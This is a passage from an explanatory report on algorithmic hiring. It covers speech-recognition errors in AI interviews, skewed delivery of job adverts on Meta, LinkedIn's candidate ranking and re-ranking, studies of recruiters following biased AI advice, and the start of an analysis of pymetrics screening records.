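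The format could help someone like the claims clerk. The interview guide tells recruiters to ask about employment gaps and job changes, so applicants can explain them. But Jabarian and Henkel did not report how applicants with gaps fared, and their main results are averages that don't show whether the mix of groups changed. The best sign of that is a survey in which 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported sex discrimination, against 6.0% of those interviewed by people. Only 14% of those who received the survey completed it, though, and the 6.0% amounts to about 20 people.

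The extra offers also depended on how the firm hires. It needs a constant supply of staff, so its recruiters can accept anyone above a certain standard. An insurer with two vacancies would still hire two people, though better interviews could change which two. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the result has limited reach because the study covered a single provider, labour market and type of job. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports Jabarian's view that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best. After the study ended, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG Global Solutions.

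In the transcripts, 5% of applicants did not get through the AI interview because they refused to talk to the machine, and another 7% because of technical failures. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI, perhaps because it could interview them straight away. Those who chose the AI scored slightly lower on the language and analytical tests than those who chose a person.

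This looks very different from the recorded interviews, which most of the people invited didn't finish, but an AI interviewer doesn't guarantee high completion. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) invited all 4,323 applicants for four jobs to an AI-led interview, and 1,108, about 26%, finished it. Those interviews took 30 to 40 minutes, compared with 10 to 20 in the Philippines. The extra length may explain the lower completion rate, but so may the country and the type of job, because no experiment has varied length alone.

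### Accents, speech differences and deafness

Both kinds of interview depend on speech recognition, and the usual measure of its accuracy is the word error rate. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) defines it as

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the software replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the speaker said. If an applicant says "I have never missed a deadline" and the software drops "never", the rate is 1/6, or 17%. Dropping "a" would give the same rate, though only the first mistake reverses the meaning.

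The best transcription systems now get about 4.4% of words wrong on average, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026). The error rate is about 2% when people read aloud and 5 to 12% when they speak spontaneously, as they do in interviews. In a 250-word answer, that is about 12 to 30 errors.

These are averages on standard test recordings, and some speakers fare much worse. *EvolveCaptions* (2025) explains that most commercial systems learn from the fluent speech of people without disabilities, so they do worse when rhythm or articulation differs. In *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026), deaf participants spoke to Amazon's Alexa in their natural voices. Alexa made no errors for half of them, had error rates between 0.6% and 31% for most of the others, and understood nothing that two of them said. Interview answers are longer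 and less predictable than commands to Alexa, so error rates in interviews could well be higher. An employer that checked only the average error rate could miss the few applicants for whom the interview didn't work at all.

None of these studies measured how the errors affected interview scores. The AI tool in the Avery experiment gave minority applicants higher scores than recruiters did, even though it worked from transcripts. This offers some reassurance about dialects common among Black and Hispanic Americans, but none about deaf speakers or people with speech impairments.

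In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado filed a complaint with state and federal regulators against the software company Intuit and the interview vendor HireVue. It filed on behalf of a Deaf Indigenous woman whom the complaint calls D.K. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K. had worked for Intuit during several tax seasons, earned bonuses every year and led a team for three. In 2024, her manager encouraged her to apply for a seasonal manager job, and the application included a HireVue video interview.

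D.K. asked for captions typed by a person. Intuit replied that HireVue's software had subtitles, but she found no option to turn them on and relied on her browser's less accurate automatic captions. Intuit rejected her, and later feedback advised her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening". The complaint also says that Intuit's software for checking whether staff followed their scripts had earlier misrecognized her speech and lowered one of her performance scores.

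The complaint argues that HireVue's software probably transcribed her speech badly and scored her lower as a result. It cites a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues in which speech recognition got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. But the complaint doesn't include her transcript or score, and its claim that software wrote the feedback email is an inference from the email's generic wording and return address.

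Both companies told HR Dive that the complaint had no merit. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said Intuit had not used a HireVue AI-based assessment, and Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. If Friedman is right, the argument about automated scoring fails, but the claim about captions would remain, because an applicant who can't follow the questions is at a disadvantage whether software or a person judges the answers.

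## Ranking on job platforms and the delivery of job adverts

Before anyone applies for a job, a platform such as Facebook decides which of its users see the advert. Recruiters also search platforms such as LinkedIn for people who haven't applied, and the platform ranks the results. Neither step rejects anyone, but a claims clerk might never hear about the job, or might appear on the ninth page of a recruiter's search results.

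### Who sees a job advert

An employer that advertises on Facebook sets a budget and describes an audience, but doesn't choose which members of that audience see the advert. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how Meta, Facebook's owner, makes that choice. Whenever a user could see an advert, Meta runs an auction among all the adverts aimed at that user. The advert with the highest total value wins:

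total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking on the advert. Meta's software usually sets the bid as well.

An employer can aim an advert at everyone and still reach mostly one sex. Suppose the insurer bids $2 per click, Meta predicts that 2% of men and 2% of women will click, and the quality score adds 1 cent, so the advert is worth 5 cents for each user. If shops pay more to reach women, the strongest competing advert might be worth 4 cents for a man and 6 cents for a woman, so only men would see the job. According to *Into the Unknown* (2026), a study of how adverts reach different groups, Lambrecht and Tucker found that more men than women saw a campaign for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral, because women cost more to reach.

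Predicted clicks can have a similar effect. If women have clicked on adverts for office jobs more often in the past, Meta might predict a click rate of 3% for women and 2% for men. The advert is then worth 7 cents if shown to a woman and 5 cents if shown to a man. If competing adverts are worth 6 cents for both, only women see the job advert. More accurate predictions would not remove this skew, because the difference in clicking is real. *Into the Unknown* cites work by Baumann and colleagues, which concluded that equal delivery would make the system perform worse even with perfect predictions. A platform that sells clicks therefore has a financial reason not to correct the skew.

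### Audits of advert delivery

Researchers have found skewed delivery for more than a decade. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, cites a 2015 study by Datta and colleagues in which women saw fewer adverts for high-paying jobs. Findings like this don't show whether the advertiser or the platform caused the difference. In 2019, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues developed a way to separate the two by running pairs of adverts under the same conditions and comparing who sees each one. Since the targeting is identical, any difference must come from the platform. They found that Facebook's delivery was skewed by sex and race.

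*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) extended the method to account for qualifications, because a platform could argue that it shows an advert to more men when more men are qualified for the job. On Facebook, delivery was skewed by sex beyond what differences in qualifications could justify. LinkedIn showed no such skew in the same test, which suggests that advertising jobs online does not inevitably produce it.

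Meta has since changed how it delivers some adverts. A 2022 settlement with the US government required it to even out the delivery of housing adverts, and it voluntarily extended the change to adverts for jobs and credit. While an advert runs, the new system compares each group's share of the advert's showings with that group's share of all the adverts the intended audience has recently seen. It then raises or lowers bids to reduce the difference. The settlement defines this difference as half the sum of the gaps for all groups. For example, if men and women should each account for 50% of showings, but women account for 60% and men for 40%, the difference is 10%.

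Imana and colleagues tested the system by running each advert twice, once declared as a housing advert, which turns the system on, and once without the declaration. They ran 36 pairs, half to study race and half to study sex, with audiences drawn from voter records in North Carolina. The racial difference was above 10% in all 18 race pairs without the system and below 10% in all of them with it. But with the system on, the adverts reached about 10% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. For a hair-product advert that normally goes mostly to Black women, both groups saw the advert less in four of the six tests. An employer on a fixed budget might therefore get a more balanced but smaller audience.

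The results for job adverts were worse. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product advert as housing, 43–44% of its showings went to Black users, close to the estimated target of 42%. Without a declaration, the share was 60–65%. When they declared it as an employment or credit advert, the share was still 55–60%. This is limited evidence, because it comes from three repetitions with one advert that wasn't for a job. Still, the housing declaration brought the share close to the target every time, while the employment declaration barely changed it.

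The settlement also measures balance by how many times an advert is shown, not how many people see it. An advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would therefore count as perfectly balanced. Imana and colleagues recommend counting the people reached. They also tested budget-splitting, an alternative to Meta's method that reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less.

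According to the US Justice Department, the settlement provided for court oversight of Meta until 27 June 2026. *Into the Unknown*, from May 2026, still found a skew in a live campaign that advertised resources for small business owners. In October 2026, the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı published *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an interview with the Dutch campaign lawyer Berty Bannor about a ruling by the Netherlands' human rights institute. Bannor said the ruling confirmed that Meta discriminates by sex when it shows job adverts. She pointed to research by the campaign group Global Witness, which had advertised real vacancies from the job site Indeed on Facebook, using gender-neutral pictures and wording. Facebook still showed the adverts selectively by sex.

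### How a platform orders candidates

*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn ranks candidates when recruiters search for them, based on LinkedIn's own publications, some of them several years old. A search engine first finds members whose job titles, skills and work history fit the search. A model then scores each match on how well qualified the person seems and how likely they are to reply to a recruiter. A well-qualified person who seems unlikely to reply can therefore rank below a weaker candidate who probably will.

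TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help with errands and odd jobs, shows clients a list of workers ordered by its own relevance score. Clients also see how many tasks each worker has completed and what share of their reviews are positive, so past clients influence later clients' choices.

To measure what a low place costs, researchers use exposure, the attention that a person's place in the list is expected to bring. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) credits Singh and Joachims with the argument, made in 2018, that researchers should judge the fairness of a ranking by exposure instead of by who is selected. The usual formula is

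exposure = 1 / log₂(1 + place)

Suppose a search returns six candidates, three from group A and three from group B, with very similar scores.

| Place | Group | Score | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | A | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | A | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | B | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 5 | B | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 6 | B | 0.77 | 0.36 |

Group A's average exposure is 0.71 and group B's is 0.39. Group B gets 45% less exposure, although its average score is only 0.03 lower. A check of selection rates would not detect this gap, because all six candidates are on the list and so the impact ratio is 1.

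The formula is a convention borrowed from research on search engines, and recruiters may behave differently. A recruiter with only six candidates would probably look at all of them, so the real difference in exposure would be smaller. In a long list, it could be larger, because the formula gives the person in 100th place an exposure of 0.15, but a recruiter who stops after the first page of 25 will never see that person.

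### How clicks feed back into the ranking

A small difference in exposure can grow if the platform learns from what recruiters do. Suppose these six people appear in 1,000 searches, and recruiters look at each person as often as the exposure formula predicts. The recruiters like all six equally and contact one in ten of those they look at. The candidate in first place gets 100 contacts, and the others get 63, 50, 43, 39 and 36. Group B gets 45% fewer contacts than group A, although its average score was only 4% lower. If the platform treats contacts as a sign of quality, group A will now seem far better than group B.

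The loop does correct some mistakes. If recruiters liked the person in fourth place twice as much as the others, that person would get 86 contacts and move up to second place. Another 1,000 searches would bring 126 more contacts, for a total of 212, and move them ahead of the person in first place, who would have 200. But if recruiters liked the person in fourth place only 10% more than the others, that person would get 47 contacts, fewer than the person in third, and stay fourth. The loop therefore tends to correct only large errors, and the original gap between the groups was small.

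A platform can avoid much of this by dividing contacts by the number of times recruiters looked at a person. In the example, that gives everybody a rate of one in ten. The method needs reliable records of those views, and it can't help people nobody has looked at, who would need something like the exploration bonus that Li and colleagues tested.

Reviews can create a similar loop, because workers with few jobs collect few reviews. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) summarises a 2017 audit of TaskRabbit and the freelance site Fiverr by Hannák and colleagues. On TaskRabbit, women had fewer reviews than men with equivalent experience, and Black workers had worse ratings. On Fiverr, Black workers had both worse ratings and fewer reviews. If a platform uses reviews to rank people, clients' prejudices can affect the ranking even if the software has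 no information about sex or race. The audit also found that TaskRabbit's results favoured men strongly for shopping jobs and least for moving jobs, and did not favour women in any category studied.

Searches for CVs showed a similar pattern. In 2018, Chen and colleagues searched as a recruiter would, using 35 terms such as "bartender", "pharmacist" and "software engineer" in 20 US cities. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019), which reused some of their data, describes 692 lists of results from one search engine, with each candidate's sex estimated from their first name. Men and women were about equally common in the data, but their shares varied widely between searches. According to *The Resume Paradox* (2023), men ranked higher on Indeed and Monster. This result is now old, and the sites may have changed their ranking methods several times since.

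### How LinkedIn re-ranks its results

One remedy is to change the order after the model has scored everyone. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn, where the three worked, did this for men and women. The target is each sex's share of all the people who match the search. If 40% of the matches are women, women should make up about 40% of the first 10 results, the first 25 and the first 100.

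The software fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, rounded down to a whole number of people, the next place goes to that group's best remaining candidate. Otherwise, it goes to the best remaining candidate from any group that hasn't reached its maximum, which is rounded up.

With the six candidates from the example and a target of 50% for each group, the new order is A, B, A, B, A, B. Average exposure is then 0.63 for group A and 0.47 for group B. Group B still gets 25% less because group A's top scorer keeps first place, which the formula gives much more exposure than any other. The rule spreads both groups throughout the list without ensuring that they get equal attention.

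In 2018, LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, showing a random half of them the re-ranked results. The share of searches that met the minimum for both sexes throughout the list rose from 33% to 95%. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates accepted changed significantly, and LinkedIn introduced the method worldwide.

Geyik and colleagues also measured how far the worse-off sex fell short of its target in the first 100 results. Their measure, the logarithm of the ratio of the group's actual share to its target share, improved from −0.259 to −0.011 on average. Their definition uses natural logarithms, which would mean the group went from about 77% of its target share to about 99%. But their worked example seems to use base-ten logarithms. If the results do too, the group started at only about 55% of its target share,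 and the improvement was much larger.

In the test, Geyik and colleagues counted the messages but did not report whether more of them went to women. The target also depends on who matched the search, so re-ranking does not help anyone the search filters out. If the recruiter requires a job title that the claims clerk has never held, the clerk won't be on the list, however well it balances men and women.

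### An outside check on LinkedIn

Behzad and colleagues audited LinkedIn's candidate search between December 2024 and May 2025, without the company's knowledge. They ran 78 searches from New York and collected about 26,000 candidates, whose sex they inferred from first names. When they checked 5,700 profiles by hand, the inferred sex matched in 95% of cases.

In nearly every search for a specific position, women's share of the first 25 results was lower than their share of all the matches. By the third or fourth page, the gap had almost disappeared. It looks as though software balanced the list overall but not at the top. Part of the gap is due to rounding, since three places can't be exactly 40% female, but women were still underrepresented at the very top after Behzad and colleagues allowed for that. In the first 25, 50, 75 and 100 results, the shortfall for whichever sex was underrepresented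 was significantly larger than the −0.011 that LinkedIn had reported.

The researchers also repeated searches over five consecutive days. Among people in the first 25 or 50 results on the first day, women were about 7 percentage points more likely than men to drop out later. A recruiter who repeats a search a day or two later could therefore lose sight of more women than men. The researchers couldn't tell whether people dropped out because they had been hired or because the order had changed.

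The audit used a cheaper version of LinkedIn's recruiting product, which shows full profiles only for people within three steps of the user's own network. Behzad and colleagues limited this problem by calculating the shortfall from 12 searches in which less than 1% of matches were hidden. LinkedIn may also have changed its method since 2019. The audit is good evidence that women were under-represented at the top of these lists, but it can't show whether re-ranking raised or lowered their share.

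### Whether a balanced list leads to balanced hiring

Re-ranking changes whom recruiters see first, but recruiters still make the choice. Sühr and colleagues asked 1,079 people recruited online to act as employers. Each saw three lists of ten TaskRabbit workers, for moving, event staffing and shopping, and chose four people from each list in order of preference. The original lists each had seven men and three women, but some participants saw versions with the sexes swapped. The workers appeared in TaskRabbit's order, in random order, or in an order produced by LinkedIn's method. The table shows the share of first choices that went to women in the original lists.

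| Job | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | LinkedIn's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10% | 22% | 28% |
| Event staffing | 16% | 22% | 29% |
| Shopping | 21% | 25% | 28% |

With LinkedIn's method, women's share of first choices came close to their 30% share of the candidates. The random order achieved more than half of that gain in every job, so much of the benefit came from removing TaskRabbit's order. However, the researchers deliberately chose lists in which most of the women were in the bottom half, so the table does not show how TaskRabbit usually treats women. Across all four choices, the gain was only 2.5 to 5 percentage points, because re-ranking mostly moved women higher among the participants' choices and had less effect on who was chosen.

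The effect also depended on the candidates' profiles. On one list, the men had completed an average of 306 tasks and the women 63. Even with LinkedIn's method, women received only 12 to 17% of the first choices from that list. Re-ranking can move people up a list immediately, but they still lack the track record that a higher place would have helped them build. On another list, the women's profiles were already strong, and re-ranking made less difference over all four choices.

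Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, studied ethnicity in Europe. They asked 142 online participants to make shortlists for ten jobs from lists of 10 or 20 invented candidates. Half the candidates had European names and half had names from countries such as Nigeria, Pakistan and Turkey. The two groups were equally qualified by design. The researchers ordered some lists by ratings of fitness for the job and weighted others heavily towards one group. The table converts their results into impact ratios for the non-European candidates. The last column covers the tasks in which participants chose mostly from the top of the list.

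| Order of the list | All tasks | Tasks where participants chose mostly from the top |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly Europeans first | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| By rated fitness | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Mostly non-Europeans first | 0.99 | 0.98 |

When the list was in order of fitness, Europeans and non-Europeans had nearly equal exposure, but non-Europeans were still less likely to be shortlisted. Putting non-Europeans first only brought the two groups level, while putting Europeans first disadvantaged non-Europeans, so participants weren't simply following the order. Fabris and colleagues conclude that equal visibility doesn't guarantee equal outcomes, and that platforms should monitor who gets shortlisted as well as who appears near the top.

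Both studies found that re-ranking helps, but they disagree about how much. In both experiments, the people choosing candidates were online participants, not professional recruiters, and Fabris and colleagues used more extreme orders than LinkedIn's. They also watched 12 people with recruiting experience do part of the task and interviewed them. Five of the 12 stressed how strongly a candidate's place in the list influences recruiters. Neither study measured actual hiring.

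Fabris and colleagues also provide rare evidence about atypical candidates. Half of their non-European candidates had studied and worked in Europe, so only their names distinguished them from the Europeans. The other half were recent migrants with foreign employers and universities, who described their experience in less common terms, such as "line operator" for a factory operative. Participants shortlisted 18% of the long-term residents, 17% of the Europeans and 12% of the recent migrants. The recent migrants also got lower fitness ratings, although the raters couldn't see names, employers or universities, so their unusual wording is the likely reason. The lower ratings would have moved them down any list ordered by fitness.

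If LinkedIn's re-ranking method were applied to ethnic groups, it would take the highest-scoring people from each group, so it would tend to fill the places for non-European candidates with long-term residents. The list would look balanced by ancestry, but the people with the least familiar careers would still be near the bottom.

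## What recruiters do with a score

Employers and vendors that use scores and ranked lists usually say that a person makes the final decision. *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) describes this as the standard pitch for AI screening, in which software finds the best candidates and people choose who moves forward. How meaningful this assurance is depends on which applications the person reads and how they treat the score.

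Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 applications for its claims clerk jobs, 500 from each of two equally able groups, A and B. A screening model recommends 120 people from group A and 80 from group B, and a recruiter picks 20 of those 200 to interview.

| What the recruiter does with the list | Interviewed from A | Interviewed from B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it, taking the same share of each group | 12 | 8 | 0.67 |
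| Corrects it | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Overrides it in favour of group A | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

The middle row shows the promised outcome, but in every row, nobody reads the other 800 applications. The recruiter can restore the balance between A and B because the list includes people from both, but can't bring back people a filter has removed, such as those with a career gap. Reviewing a shortlist can therefore restore the mix of groups more easily than the range of backgrounds.

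### Choosing with biased advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely people follow biased advice. It analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited online, most with little or no hiring experience. Each person screened CVs for four jobs, either high-paid ones such as sales engineer or low-paid ones such as housekeeper. For each job they saw five men: two White candidates, two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one plainly unqualified candidate. They had four minutes to choose three for the next stage. The researchers matched the four qualified candidates on work history, using ratings from an earlier group of participants, and signalled race through names and membership of student and heritage organisations.

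Participants evaluated candidates for the first job without advice. For the other three jobs, they saw recommendations that the researchers had written to look like an AI system's. One set was balanced, one was moderately biased, and one was severely biased. The moderately biased set either copied or reversed the preferences of the older embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had audited. The severely biased set recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

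Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two people of one race and one of the other. The table shows how often those two were White in 1,526 usable decisions.

| Advice | Share of advice favouring White candidates | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately pro-White | 74–77% | 75% | 70% |
| Severely pro-White | 100% | 90% | 85% |
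| Moderately against White candidates | 24–26% | 25% | 23% |
| Severely against White candidates | 0% | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no clear racial preference when they received no advice or balanced advice. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices matched it almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. Even participants who called the advice poor followed it to some extent.

The 90% in Norton's headline is the share of decisions in which White candidates were the majority, always two out of three, when participants got the most extreme advice for high-paid jobs. The participants weren't recruiters. With that advice, about 95% of White candidates and 55% of the others were selected, an impact ratio of 0.58, compared with 0.99 without advice. That is still a large effect, but the study's design probably makes it larger than it would be in practice. The four qualified candidates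 were almost equally good, so the advice was the only obvious reason to prefer one over another, and participants lost nothing by following it.

Half the participants took an implicit association test before they screened the CVs. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that taking it cut bias by 13%. That figure is a shift of about 13 percentage points towards Black and Hispanic candidates for high-paid jobs, and none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The result justifies testing this kind of training further, but not yet relying on it.

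### Professionals who were paid for good choices

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a comparable experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers, and the human resources professionals earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums.

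A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model that used sex and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" model that didn't use those two features. The researchers told both groups which model they had, and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

These professionals followed the advice only weakly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Yet this slight influence changed which sex they favoured. Professionals deciding alone favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the generic model favoured men. The fair model did not remove the bias by nationality. Italians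 tended to prefer Italians and Germans to prefer Germans, and these preferences affected choices as much with a model as without one.

EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Both experiments support that, although Wilson's participants copied the advice they were given and the Commission's mostly ignored it. Most of the Commission's participants would have earned more by always following the advice. The candidates in their experiment differed in education, age and interview score, which gave participants other reasons to choose between them. The participants were also professionals with money at stake. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which of them matters most.

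### What happened in real hiring

One of Sweden's largest food retailers began using algorithms in recruitment, partly to make its workforce more diverse. Bursell and Roumbanis (2024), in *After the algorithms*, used its employment records and job applications to compare traditional with algorithmic recruitment during the changeover. Diversity fell, which they attribute mainly to how recruiting managers responded to the algorithm, not to bias in the algorithm itself.

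A neutral tool could reduce the diversity of hires by changing how managers choose. Suppose that 30% of applicants and 30% of the people a tool recommends belong to a minority. A manager who used to assess each person's ability might now assume that everyone on the list is able, choose by "fit", and hire 20% from the minority. An audit of the tool would find nothing wrong. These figures are illustrative, not the retailer's. A comparison over time at one company can also reflect other changes, such as a different mix of applicants.

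The largest recent field study, Kaya and Bogers's *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), points the other way. It analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex, where Kaya works, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the software recommended 100 people from a database of over 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through these recommendations or search for themselves instead, and they typically contacted about 20 people. The results hid names, photos and sex. Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of being contacted by men's, counting everyone whose CV was online that month.

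| Who chose | Vacancies | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|---|
| The software's top picks, if recruiters had simply contacted them | All | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 21,695 | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list, all contacts | 37,070 | 0.85 |
| Of these, contacts from the list | 37,070 | 0.79 |
| Of these, contacts from their own later searches | 37,070 | 0.88 |

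Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together produce fairer results than either alone. The evidence is good for one part of that claim, that people improve on the software. In the vacancies where recruiters looked at the list, the software's top picks would have given a ratio of 0.71, and the recruiters reached 0.85.

The claim that seeing the list also improves recruiters' own choices is much weaker. Recruiters decided when to use it, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy looked to fill. The software's picks were already closer to parity in the vacancies where recruiters used it (0.71) than in the rest (roughly 0.68). That difference of about 0.03 could account for most of the 0.04 gap between the two groups of recruiters. The ratios also compare contacts with the whole database, not with the people qualified for each job, so part of the shortfall may reflect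 which jobs employers were trying to fill.

Software can also correct its users' bias. In experiments by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, evaluators stopped marking women down once they saw AI scores. No study explains why the Swedish managers narrowed the mix and the Danish recruiters widened it. The Danes couldn't see candidates' names and could look beyond the list, both of which plausibly helped.

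### The case against overruling the score

Encouraging people to overrule biased advice may not be a good remedy, because the best evidence about managers who overruled advice is discouraging. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry or call centre work. The firms introduced an online test of skills, personality and judgement at different times in different places. The test rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red, and managers could hire whomever they liked.

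Introducing the test lengthened the average stay of new hires by about 25%. This matters in a job that half of workers leave within 99 days, after weeks of paid training. To measure how often managers overruled the test, Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired someone over a better-rated applicant who went without a job, then divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for three places, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. The yellow was hired over four greens, which makes four exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have made 18 exceptions, six for each yellow, so the rate is 4/18, or 22%, which is also the average in the data.

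The 445 managers varied widely in how often they made exceptions. Those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. Some applicants whom managers passed over were hired there in a later month, which allowed a more direct comparison. Greens and yellows who had been passed over for a red stayed 14% and 12% longer than the red did. Workers hired by managers who often made exceptions weren't noticeably more productive per hour, so there was little sign that these managers were accepting shorter stays in return for faster work.

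Managers who overrule a test may therefore be acting on bias or mistakes more than on insight. But the study's data did not include job offers, so hiring a yellow applicant after every green one had declined looks like overruling the test. Controls for local labour markets and a check on pools with many green applicants reduce this problem but do not remove it.

The study also measured how long workers stayed but not their backgrounds, so it can't show whether exceptions made the workforce more or less diverse. An exception might let in someone with an unusual career or the manager's friend. There was also some reason to trust the test, because its developer had chosen questions that predicted how workers later performed. There is less reason to defer to a model trained to copy past hiring decisions, or to a language model that hasn't been checked against job performance.

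### Why laboratory results may not carry over

Aylin Caliskan, one of Wilson's co-authors, told HRD that the team built an experiment because real hiring data are almost impossible to get. Some differences between the experiment and real screening could make its results overstate the real effect, and others could make them understate it.

Wilson's participants received $8.65 whatever they chose, whereas a recruiter is accountable to the manager who interviews the shortlist. That gives recruiters a reason to take more care over each candidate, but not necessarily to be fairer. In interviews after the Commission's experiment, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

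Recruiters probably rely on scores more when they have many CVs to review. The participants had about a minute for each qualified CV, while recruiters hiring software engineers spent a median of 31 seconds in a study that Li and colleagues cite. Experience may not prevent this. Kaya and Bogers cite work by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a high-quality tool, apparently because the experienced recruiters stopped paying attention.

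Both experiments also showed participants every candidate, including those the advice marked down. Real recruiters often see only part of the pool, so in this respect the experiments understate the software's influence. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, a CV-writing company, in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

### What a useful review would include

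A reviewer who reads only the recommended applications can't find out which applicants the tool wrongly rejected. The simplest remedy is to read a random sample of the rejections. The insurer could draw 100 of its 800 rejected applications at random, mix them with some recommended ones, remove the scores and ask a recruiter whom to interview. If the recruiter picks 15 of the 100, the tool has probably rejected about 120 people worth interviewing, and almost certainly more than 70. At 31 seconds per CV, reading the 100 takes less than an hour.

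A random sample will include few people from any small group. If 40 of the 800 have a career gap, the sample will include only about five of them, so the insurer would need to read all 40 to learn how the tool treats people like the claims clerk. The recruiter may also favor the same kinds of applicants as the tool does, and so agree with its mistakes. The only way to find out is to interview a few of the rejected applicants anyway, as Cowgill's experiment did with people the recruiters would have turned down.

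When an application reaches a recruiter, the employer could ask for a judgement before showing the score, and record both, to see how often the score changes recruiters' minds and in whose favour. It should also calculate an impact ratio for each step separately. In the example at the start, the tool's step has a ratio of 0.67. The recruiter who overrides the list in favour of group A interviews 12.5% of the group A applicants on it and 6.25% of those from group B, so that step has a ratio of 0.50, a larger disparity that an audit of the tool alone would miss.

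Recruiters also need to find out how their decisions turned out. The professionals in the Commission's study complained that they never learned whether they or the model had been right, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override it. An employer can provide both the feedback and the guidance by recording the reason for each override and later comparing those hires with the others. It could then let recruiters overrule the score for the kinds of reasons that have proved sound, such as an explanation for a career gap that the score didn't reflect.

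## Whether shared tools reject the same people: the measurements

An employer can find out whom its tool misses by reading a sample of its own rejections, but this won't show whether other employers' tools miss the same people. That requires the same person's results at many employers. No single employer has those records, but a vendor that screens for many employers does. Bommasani and colleagues obtained such records from one vendor, pymetrics, to study the effects of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

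### The pymetrics records

The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Most of the positions were white-collar, but about 13% of the applications were for manual jobs such as moving goods. Harver now owns pymetrics (General, 2026, *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*). The company changed hands in August 2022, so most of the records predate the sale.

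Each model scored how closely an applicant's play resembled that of the client's current employees rather than random players, and recommended anyone who scored above 0.5. The client influences the model mainly by choosing which employees to include, and the score predicts good work only to the extent that those employees do good work.

Pymetrics also tried to remove gaps between groups from each model before using it. In a study the company paid for, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The company's own published audits, which pooled all its recommendations, showed no gap that would call for scrutiny. Bana told HR Dive that she had expected its algorithms to be an example of best practice.

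### Gaps that disappear in an average

A pooled audit can miss large gaps. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, and each job draws 500 applicants from each of two groups.

| Job | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67 for A |
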